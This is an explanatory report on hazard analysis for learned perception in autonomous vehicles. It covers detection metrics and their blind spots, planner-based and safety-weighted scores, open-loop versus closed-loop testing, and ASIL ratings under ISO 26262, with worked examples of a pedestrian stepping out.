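# Hazard analysis and acceptable error rates for AI perception in autonomous vehicles

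## How automated vehicles perceive, and what hazard and risk mean

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Engineers call the software an automated driving system (ADS) when it does all the driving, at least under stated conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. In the next step, called perception, software trained on large collections of examples turns the data into a description of the surroundings, such as where cars and cyclists are and whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Most perception errors have no consequence, but a few could kill someone.

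Hazard analysis identifies which behaviours of the vehicle could hurt people, what could cause them and how rare they have to be. For example, a car driving along a city street at 30 km/h has to brake when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans. Most of what follows concerns how the car might fail to brake, and how often that could happen before the car was too dangerous to use.

### From the sensors to the brakes

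*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a series of separate modules. It starts with the sensors, which complement one another. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. A localisation module compares the sensor measurements with a stored map to work out where the car is.

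Perception then has to pick the person out of the data, label the object "pedestrian" and estimate its position and velocity. Prediction extrapolates the pedestrian's movement a few seconds ahead. Planning computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of the predicted position, which here means braking hard. Control converts the plan into brake commands.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, call the output of perception the "world model". They point out that the decision-making software has to treat this model as the truth because it has nothing else to check it against. If a pedestrian is missing from the world model, even a planner that works correctly will drive straight on. A wrong label can also cause harm, because the forecast of where an object will go depends partly on what kind of object it is. Molloy and McDermid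 note that this was one of the factors in the US investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle.

The pedestrian also has to appear in the world model early enough. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated the distance needed for an automatic emergency stop at 30 km/h. The car travels a little over 3 m during 0.4 seconds of processing, and braking on a slippery surface takes about 12 m more. Adding a safety margin of 2 m, and 4 m for the part of the car in front of the rear axle, brings the total to 22 m, rounded up. Detecting the pedestrian at 30 m therefore leaves enough room to stop, but detection at 10 m is too late on that surface, even though a benchmark may still count the pedestrian as detected.

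*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned methods are used in object detection and tracking, are widely used in prediction, and have a growing role in planning. The software learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, so a safety engineer has no written rule to inspect.

### End-to-end models

Some companies have replaced the series of modules with an end-to-end model, which takes in sensor data, outputs driving actions, and is trained as a whole. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced the thousands of lines of hand-written rules in its Full Self-Driving software with a single neural network in 2024. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach.

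Researchers disagree about how far the industry has moved towards end-to-end systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) see a decisive shift by 2025, while Ullrich and colleagues (2026) still describe the state of the art as mostly modular. This is probably partly because they use "end-to-end" differently. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end if its developers optimise it as a whole for the final driving task, even if it produces maps and object lists along the way.

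Waymo's design is partly end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts train together and exchange learned numerical summaries, but which also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard layer then checks each path the model proposes. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has the most driverless experience of any firm but, as Axios notes, would also gain the most if regulators adopted its standards.

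The difference matters for hazard analysis because when a system produces a list of objects, an engineer can compare the list with the real street and count the missing pedestrians. A model that goes straight from pixels to steering may contain no such list, in which case the engineer can only observe that the car did not brake.

### Who has to notice the error

Failing to detect a pedestrian is less dangerous if an attentive human is ready to brake. The human's role is usually described using a taxonomy from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to the roles that the design assigns to the human and the system. Actual behaviour does not change the level, so a driver who stops watching the road while using a driver-assistance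 system is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking alone does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only briefly.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the human must notice any pedestrian the software misses. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." The same is true of newer systems that can handle a whole city trip, which Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++", although SAE has no such level. At Level 3, the system drives and the human may look away, but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within its service area, as in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat.

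The Level 3 takeover request mostly doesn't protect the pedestrian. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, a glossary entry that reproduces SAE's wording, explains that a Level 3 system issues the request because it may be unable to bring the car to safety by itself in every situation. But the software can only issue a request about a problem it has detected, so a pedestrian who is absent from the world model doesn't trigger one. Levels 3 and 4 are nearly the same for this kind of error, since nobody is watching the road in either case.

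*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system and shows how much a supervising driver contributes to safety. In a lane-keeping aid, engineers can cap the steering force so that the driver can always overpower it. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. Without a supervising driver, that simple fix is unavailable, and safety depends on the parts that detect danger and react to it.

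### Missed objects, false alarms and the usual scores

To score a detector, researchers run it on recordings in which people have marked every real object. A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. Here are some invented counts for a test with 100 pedestrians:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian present |
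|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 90 correct detections | 30 false alarms |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 missed objects | no meaningful count |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 90 / (90 + 30), or 75%. The two can differ widely. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a recorded street scene in which a detector raised no false alarms but missed four of nine objects, including a cyclist. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 55.6%.

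These counts depend on the rule for deciding whether a detector has found an object. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rule, which divides the area where the reported box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and accepts the detection if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. The driving benchmark *nuScenes* (2019) instead uses the distance between the two centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Under the 4 m limit, a detection counts even if it places a pedestrian almost 4 m from the true position.

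Detectors also attach a confidence score to each report, and engineers set a threshold below which the system discards reports. A lower threshold catches more real pedestrians but lets in more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds for one class of object. It is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R, or ∫ P(R) dR from 0 to 1. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard benchmark score, is the mean of AP over all classes. A detector with an AP of 0.8 for cars, 0.6 for pedestrians and 0.4 for cyclists has an mAP of 0.6. A missed pedestrian affects the score equally whether they stood in front of the car or far off on the pavement.

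### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is the injury itself, such as a pedestrian's broken leg or death. A hazard is a behaviour or state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some traffic situations, such as failing to brake for a person in its path. The definition covers any cause, so failing to brake is the same hazard whether it results from sun glare, a software bug or a dead sensor. Werling and colleagues deliberately identify hazardous behaviours before they look into causes. A hazard does not always lead to harm, since the pedestrian may jump back.

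Many perception errors never become hazards. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF is the mean time between failures), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the vehicle's safety decision, so that the car brakes unnecessarily or fails to brake when it must. For example, falsely detecting an object in the next lane may not change the decision, but falsely detecting one straight ahead can cause an emergency stop, which is dangerous if another car is following closely.

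Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity. Werling and colleagues express it as injuries per hour of driving, with separate rates for light, severe and fatal injuries. For a brief event like the pedestrian stepping out, they multiply four quantities:

injuries per hour = (such events per hour) × (probability that the car reacts wrongly) × (probability that a collision follows) × (probability that the collision injures someone)

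A better detector mainly lowers the probability of a wrong reaction. The other quantities depend heavily on where and how fast the car drives, so engineers define an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Werling and colleagues use the example of a system for traffic jams on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h and never in rain or roadworks. Pedestrians seldom step out there, so the same detector would pose a higher risk on a shopping street.

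Carmakers use three international documents in this area. ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448 addresses hazards caused by a system's limits when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both approaches to machine learning.

### Errors per what?

An error rate means little without its unit, and studies in this field use very different units, so their figures are not directly comparable. Feifel and colleagues count false alarms per image, Werling and colleagues estimate missed pedestrians per encounter and injuries per hour, and Waymo (2026) reports crashes over more than 220 million miles.

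A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30 × 60 × 60 = 108,000 frames an hour. Even a detector with only one false alarm in 10,000 frames would produce about 11 false alarms an hour.

Converting a per-frame error rate into a per-encounter rate is harder, because the result depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for two seconds, or 60 frames, in each of 100 encounters, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of the 6,000 frames, a rate of 1%. If the misses fall in 60 different encounters, each lasts a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 30 km/h moves less than 30 cm, and the car will most likely brake every time. If all 60 fall in the same encounter, the pedestrian never enters the world model and the car does not brake.

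Converting a failure rate per encounter into a rate per hour requires knowing how often people step out. A detector that fails in one encounter out of 1,000 will fail once in 10,000 hours if such an encounter happens every 10 hours, and once in a million hours if it happens every 1,000 hours. Converting a rate per mile into a rate per hour requires knowing the vehicle's speed. One crash per million miles is one in about 54,000 hours at 30 km/h and one in about 13,000 hours at 120 km/h.

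People who build detectors mostly count errors per frame or per object, while people who decide how much injury is tolerable count injuries per hour or per mile. Relating the two means estimating how many people a car will injure if its detector misses a given share of pedestrians, or how many pedestrians the detector may miss if injuries are to stay within a tolerable limit.

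## What accuracy scores leave out

Suppose engineers run two pedestrian detectors on the same recordings, which show 1,000 pedestrians. Each detector finds 900 of them, misses 100 and raises the same number of false alarms. Detector A misses people standing on pavements more than 50 m away, while detector B misses people crossing the road within 15 m of the car. If their confidence scores also follow the same pattern, the detectors have identical precision-recall curves and the same mAP, because the calculation does not include the position of a missed person. A car with detector B would still be far more likely to run someone over.

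Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a false alarm directly in front of the vehicle lowers a detector's mAP about as much as one 30 m behind it.

Averaging over classes also hides differences in performance between them. The nuScenes benchmark covers ten kinds of object, including road barriers, and weights each equally in its mean average precision (mAP). A detector that loses five points of average precision on pedestrians and gains five on barriers has the same mAP as before.

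*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) measured how detection errors affect driving. The team, from the Japanese self-driving company TIER IV, added a chosen error to the true positions of all objects in a set of recorded scenes, then had a planner drive through a simulation using the altered data. Their driving score has a maximum of 1 and covers collisions and other aspects of driving.

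| Error added | mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 77.3 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 77.3 | 0.925 |

Errors that placed nearby objects too close did not harm driving, because the car stopped earlier. Errors that placed them too far away cut the driving score by about 8%, though mAP was practically the same in both cases. Errors beyond 20 m gave a lower mAP than either, but hardly affected driving.

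Two other errors in the same experiment lowered the driving score but left mAP at 100. The driving score fell to 0.898 when the detections arrived half a second late (a car at 30 km/h covers about 4 m in that time), and to 0.654 when every object was rotated by 45 degrees. The errors were artificial and only one planner was tested, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to a real vehicle. But Tanaka and colleagues also re-scored real detectors under stricter rules that included rejecting any detection that put the near side of an object more than 0.5 m too far away. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored higher than the lidar detector CenterPoint on mAP (68.4 to 56.3) but lower on the stricter score (26.0 to 36.9).

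### What the test recordings contain

A score also depends on which recordings the engineers chose. Suppose 98% of the pedestrians in a test appear in daylight, where the detector finds 95% of them, and 2% appear on rainy nights, where it finds half. Overall recall is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%, close to the daylight figure. A taxi service that meets 30% of its pedestrians on rainy nights and the rest in daylight would get a recall of 81.5% from the same detector. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for this kind of mismatch between test data and actual use.

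Public datasets are small enough to make this a practical worry. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, less than six hours in total, from busy roads in Boston and Singapore. Oboril and colleagues wanted to study motorway driving but found no public perception dataset of it that was large enough, so they tested their detector on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. For traffic behaviour they had 150 hours of drone footage of German motorways, but the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with every file they added.

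The labels can also be wrong. If the people labelling a recording overlook a pedestrian, the test counts a correct detection of that pedestrian as a false alarm and does not penalise a miss. The score is most misleading when the detector misses the same pedestrians as the labellers, such as someone in dark clothes half hidden behind a van. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, the labellers mark 980, and the detector finds 970 of those and none of the other 20. Measured recall is 970 / 980, or 99%, but true recall is 97%. The detector misses 30 pedestrians, three times the 10 misses counted in the test.

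Averages can also hide differences between groups of pedestrians. In a hypothetical test where 5% of the pedestrians are children, a detector that finds 97% of adults and 77% of children has an overall recall of 96%, although it misses children more than seven times as often as adults. Researchers have been looking for gaps by age and gender since at least 2019. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) extends the search to the pedestrian's pose and how much of the body is hidden. Both matter when someone steps out between two vans, partly hidden and in mid-stride.

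Even if a perception system missed the same share of pedestrians in every age group, the harm would not be equal, because older pedestrians are more likely to be seriously injured when hit at the same speed. The safety metric from Gamerdinger and colleagues uses a statistical model of real pedestrian accidents to estimate the chance of serious injury from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. For an impact at 30 km/h, the model gives about 28% for a 30-year-old and 62% for an 80-year-old.

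### Which misses matter

Oboril and colleagues turn their definition of a safety-relevant error, one that changes the vehicle's safety decision, into a rule that a computer can check. For a miss, or for an object placed too far away, the error is safety-relevant if

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

The car appears to have enough room but does not. If the detector reports nothing, the perceived distance counts as infinite. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how much room a vehicle must keep, gives the required distance based on speed, reaction time and braking.

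This example assumes that the car is travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) on a dry road, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car covers 8.33 × 0.5 = 4.2 m before the brakes act and 8.33² / (2 × 8) = 4.3 m while braking, for a total of 8.5 m. With a margin of 2 m, the required distance is 10.5 m.

| Pedestrian's real distance | Distance the detector reports | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|---|
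| 9 m | 10.8 m | Yes |
| 9 m | 9.6 m | No, the car brakes anyway |
| 9 m | Nothing reported | Yes |
| 20 m | Nothing reported | Not yet |

At 9 m the car can still stop half a metre short of the pedestrian if it brakes at once. In the first row it does not brake at once, because the planner's estimate leaves 30 cm to spare. The estimate is off by only 1.8 m, so nuScenes would count the detection as correct under two of its four distance limits.

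The last row shows that the safety relevance of a miss depends on more than the detector. On the slippery road that Feifel and colleagues assumed, the required distance was 22 m, so missing a pedestrian at 20 m would already be safety-relevant. On the dry road, the same miss would become safety-relevant if it lasted another 1.1 seconds.

Oboril and colleagues wrote the rule for a car following another vehicle in its lane, where one distance describes the situation. This limits its use for a pedestrian on the kerb, who is not yet in the car's path. Whether the car should brake then depends on a prediction of where the pedestrian will go.

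### Scoring a detector by what the planner does

Instead of writing rules about distance, one can ask a planner. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network on nuScenes to forecast where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. The network divides the surroundings into squares of 0.3 m and, for a series of moments over nearly four seconds, gives each square a probability that the car will be there. They run it twice for each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two forecasts differ:

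PKL = sum over future moments of D(P, Q), where D(P, Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the forecast from the true objects, Q is the forecast from the detections, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

In a simplified case, the planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. If the detector finds the pedestrian, the planner gives 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian, these probabilities swap, and D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car instead, the probability of stopping might drop from 90% to 89%, and D is about 0.0005. The first miss counts more than 3,000 times as much, without anyone having to specify that pedestrians ahead matter more than parked cars.

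To check the ranking against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed workers on a crowdsourcing site two sets of faulty detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. The comparison covered 75 scenes, all chosen because PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which is half mAP and half a measure of errors in position, size, direction and speed. The 79% therefore applies only to scenes where PKL and NDS disagree, and the study did not test PKL against mAP alone. The workers were laypeople, and some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task. The result supports PKL as a description of what looks dangerous to people, but it does not show that PKL predicts crashes.

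Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change of path is a poor measure of harm. A car may swerve widely around a traffic cone that does not exist and hurt nobody, or shift slightly to one side and hit a real one. They propose measuring how much a perception error changes the planner's comparison of its possible actions. In their example, hitting a cone scores −10, braking hard scores −5, and the real cone stands clear of the car's path, so driving on scores 0. A detector that wrongly places the cone in the path lowers the score for driving on to −10, so the car brakes. The error has changed the difference between the two scores by 10 points. An error that leaves the difference unchanged gets no weight, however large it looks on a map. The method requires a planner that assigns explicit values to outcomes, which many learned planners do not do.

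In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well such scores correlate with driving outcomes. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. Each detector drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in the CARLA simulator with the same planner. The table gives the correlation of each score with the outcomes, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

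| Score computed from recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision weighted by direction accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The last two rows are planner-based scores, which measure the distance in metres between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detections. They predicted collisions less well than average precision did, so Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on planner-based scores alone. They did not test PKL, which compares probabilities rather than distances, and a different planner might have given different results. Still, anyone who proposes a planner-based score now has to show that it predicts collisions better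 than average precision does.

I think the high correlation for average precision is consistent with the criticism of mAP, though the two may seem to conflict.

The 16 detectors varied widely in quality, and half of them were only half trained. A detector that is poor everywhere is also poor near the car, so average precision is useful for telling good detectors from bad ones. It does not help in choosing between detectors A and B, which have equal scores. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, the correlation between average precision and collisions rose to 0.955.

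### Safety metrics from 2025 and 2026

Several newer metrics include the danger of each error in the score without running a planner. They follow *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2020, whose metric penalises a detector for missing objects in zones where a collision is possible.

EPSM, a metric from Gamerdinger and colleagues, weights each missed object by its criticality times its severity. Criticality reflects how soon and how closely the object and the car will meet, and severity reflects the likely injury. The worst miss then counts 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many low-stakes successes cannot outweigh one dangerous miss. EPSM scores lane detection separately. The tests used 159 simulated crash scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset and a statistical model of a detector instead of a real one. In one scenario,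 the detector misses a car approaching from the left. As the two cars converge, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the conventional F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

This shows that EPSM responds to the danger its designers had in mind, but not that a detector with a better EPSM score crashes less. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that the metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dataset to compare ways of deciding which objects are relevant. Combining several measures improved the accuracy of that decision by up to 100%, which suggests that individual measures can be quite unreliable.

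Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the manoeuvre it would demand. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking needed to avoid it at any time during the miss. If the object is stationary, the formula reduces to

braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For the car at 30 km/h, an undetected pedestrian at 9 m demands 5.3 m/s², which falls in their "critical" band. At 20 m the figure is just under 2 m/s², which they class as safe. For a false alarm, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it, and a third measure covers steering.

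They applied this to the errors three detection systems made on cars and trucks, not pedestrians, in nuScenes and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The false alarms also show that error counts can mislead. On nuScenes, CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than an older system did, about 40,000 against 36,000, but these false detections were briefer and would have caused a third less unnecessary braking.

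Even the errors above the thresholds are mostly harmless. The method ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding errors worth a closer look, not as a substitute for tests in which the system drives.

Only one of the newer metrics comes with a direct comparison to collisions. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) base their metric, NDS-USC, on the observation that a box drawn too close to the car is safer than one drawn too far away. NDS-USC averages NDS with a score for whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the object does. In simulated driving tests from an earlier study by the same group, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.925 for NDS-USC, 0.806 for NDS and 0.699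 for mAP. The mAP correlation is well below the 0.903 that Schreier and colleagues found for average precision, so these correlations evidently depend a good deal on the detectors and the simulation.

Liao and colleagues also used the idea in training, changing the training objective of an end-to-end model, SparseDrive, to put more weight on the side of each object nearest the car. The share of planned paths that ran into another road user fell 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though the model's detection accuracy score, NDS, fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. The model never drove, so these collisions are overlaps between planned paths and recorded traffic.

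None of these studies compares its metric with crashes on real roads. For now, a good score on any of these metrics is a reason to prefer one detector over another, but it is little help in estimating how many people either would injure.

### Judging decisions from recordings

Planners and end-to-end models are harder to score than detectors because a traffic situation usually has more than one acceptable response. The easier method is open-loop testing, in which the model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, and the score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The model's choice has no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the model's decisions, and the model must respond to the situations that result.

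How closely a model matches the human path can be almost unrelated to safety. In one scene of a hypothetical 1,000-scene test, a pedestrian steps out and the human driver stops after 8.5 m. A model that ignores the pedestrian but matches the human in every other scene has travelled 25 m after three seconds, 16.5 m past where the human stopped. Averaged over all 1,000 scenes, its error at the three-second mark is less than 2 cm. A model that brakes for the pedestrian but is 10 cm off in every scene gets a worse score.

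Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that earlier researchers gave a small neural network only the car's own speed and acceleration. The network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes without any information about the road or anyone on it.

Guan and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two kinds of test to several causes. An open-loop score can fall when the model chooses a valid alternative, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human driver overtook. The test also covers only positions that a human driver reached. A model that drifts 20 cm towards the kerb every second starts each recorded scene back in the middle of the lane, but on the road it would soon reach a position absent from its training data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test cannot measure whether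 a model recovers from its own mistakes. The recorded traffic also does not react to the model, so cutting in front of another car looks safe as long as that car's recorded path stays clear.

Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results to see how well the two kinds of test agree. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems closer to the human path always scored higher. With so few systems, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. UniAD, the system closest to the human path, had the second-worst driving score.

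The overall score of NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, tracked closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. NAVSIM checks a four-second planned path for collisions, leaving the road, and lack of progress. The collision component alone reached a correlation of only 0.45. Wang and colleagues point out that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little difference to rank them by. But those scores correspond to failure rates of 2.2% and 0.5%, a more than fourfold difference that matters a great deal for safety.

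Part of the problem is that the closed-loop score measures more than safety. Under the scoring rules used in the seven-system comparison, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.5, and each episode of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow episodes therefore lower the score slightly more (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) than hitting a pedestrian does. For hazard analysis, the number of collisions is more informative than the driving score.

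Open-loop results are still useful for tracking progress on one design. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from Waymo that, within one family of models, closed-loop failures fall predictably as open-loop error falls. The relationship does not hold between families, so a developer cannot use open-loop error to compare its design with a competitor's.

Simulation also has weaknesses. Scores from repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points out of 100, and results depend on the simulator's physics and on how its road users behave. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that simulated drivers who react to the car may do so unrealistically. Its own benchmark has the other road users replay real recorded movements, which are realistic but don't respond to the car, so a simulated pedestrian walks on regardless of what the car does. Guan and colleagues recommend that every system have at least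 one score from real recordings and one from a simulation in which other road users react.

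## Identifying and rating hazards under the road-vehicle standards

Engineers start a hazard analysis by listing behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake or braking for no reason, and pairing each one with the traffic situations in which it could hurt someone. They call each pair a hazardous event, as Hawkins explains in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York. Failing to brake does no harm on an empty road but can kill a pedestrian who has just stepped out from between two parked vans. The engineers then rate each hazardous event and write a safety requirement for the vehicle if the risk is too high to accept.

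The number of pairs can easily become unmanageable. Werling and colleagues limit it by describing each situation using only details that affect the consequences. Rain makes a car more likely to fail to detect a pedestrian, but they reason that it does not change what the collision does to the person. They therefore leave rain out at this stage and consider it when they estimate how often the car fails.

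Not every pair leads to a requirement. One of BMW's examples is a tree that falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead in a motorway traffic jam. Werling and colleagues estimate that this happens once in about 170 million hours of driving, and accept the risk even though the car would not react. The carmaker can also change the product, for example by leaving out automatic lane changes if they would need an unrealistically low failure rate. Otherwise the engineers write a requirement, such as "the system shall avoid a collision with a pedestrian who steps into its path". A second requirement, against unnecessary hard braking, keeps them from meeting the first by making the car brake too readily.

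### Rating a missed pedestrian and a needless stop

In ISO 26262, the standard for faults, this procedure is called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales, summarised here from Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

| Scale | Classes |
|---|---|
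| Severity of the injury | S0 none; S1 light or moderate; S2 severe, survival probable; S3 life-threatening, survival uncertain |
| Exposure to the situation | E1 very low probability; E2 low; E3 medium; E4 high |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0 controllable in general; C1 simply controllable; C2 normally controllable; C3 difficult or impossible to control |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. The standard uses a lookup table, but except for S0 and C0, adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

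One example of a hazard is a driverless car not braking for a pedestrian on a city street. Under the injury model described earlier, an 80-year-old hit at 30 km/h has a 62% chance of serious injury, so a cautious team would rate severity S3. Exposure measures how often people step out, regardless of how often the detector fails. The standard's guidance assigns E3 to situations that an average driver meets at least once a month and E4 to those that arise on almost every drive. If someone steps out once every 10 hours of driving and the car drives an hour a day, this happens about three times a month, which is E3. Controllability is C3 because nobody in the car is ready to brake and the pedestrian may not be able to jump clear. The ratings add up to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. On a shopping street where people step out on almost every trip, exposure rises to E4 and the result is ASIL D.

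Needless hard braking mainly endangers people in the car behind. In slow city traffic, their injuries would probably be light (S1). Another car follows closely on almost every drive (E4), and its driver can normally stop in time (C2). These ratings add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A. At 120 km/h on a motorway, the same braking could kill someone, which raises the severity to S3 and the result to ASIL C. If a single requirement covers both roads, it takes the stricter level, ASIL C.

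The ASIL then determines how rigorously engineers must develop everything that helps meet the requirement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives an example from software error handling. For ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced functions after an error. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

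A perception engineer cannot work out a detector's acceptable error rate from an ASIL alone. Werling and colleagues show this with a stopped car that partly blocks the lane, which they expect an automated car to encounter every 50 hours. To stay within their risk budget, the automated car may fail to react in at most one of two million such encounters. The ISO 26262 ratings for the same hazard give ASIL B, which does not specify this limit.

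### Why missed pedestrians are not faults

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from the intended behaviour, and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car whose specification does not require it to slow down for potholes. Hitting one at full speed is then not a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it.

Learned perception has a more basic problem, because nobody can write a full specification for it. Salay and colleagues point out that the standard's development process relies on a complete description of what each component should do, which engineers use to verify it. For pedestrian recognition, engineers can state only a few properties. Salay and colleagues suggest one, that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which would help filter out false alarms. Training examples take the place of the rest of the specification,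 but they are always incomplete, so a detector could reproduce every label in its training data and still miss a person carrying a mattress.

ISO 26262 also expects engineers to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m along the road. No current perception system does this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Even after the team has fixed every known bug and replaced every faulty sensor, the detector will still miss some pedestrians. The standard accepts a low rate of random hardware failures, such as a chip that dies, but has no equivalent allowance for perception errors.

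Under ISO 26262, engineers may develop redundant channels to a lower ASIL only if each channel could meet the safety requirement alone. A camera, radar or lidar channel that occasionally misses a pedestrian cannot do this. Werling and colleagues therefore keep every channel at the original ASIL, even though the other two would usually detect a pedestrian that one missed.

Salay and colleagues thought that recognising human categories such as "pedestrian" might require machine learning, and proposed relaxing the requirement for a complete specification while adding safeguards such as redundant detectors. They advised against encouraging end-to-end models, whose internal structure can change arbitrarily with each retraining.

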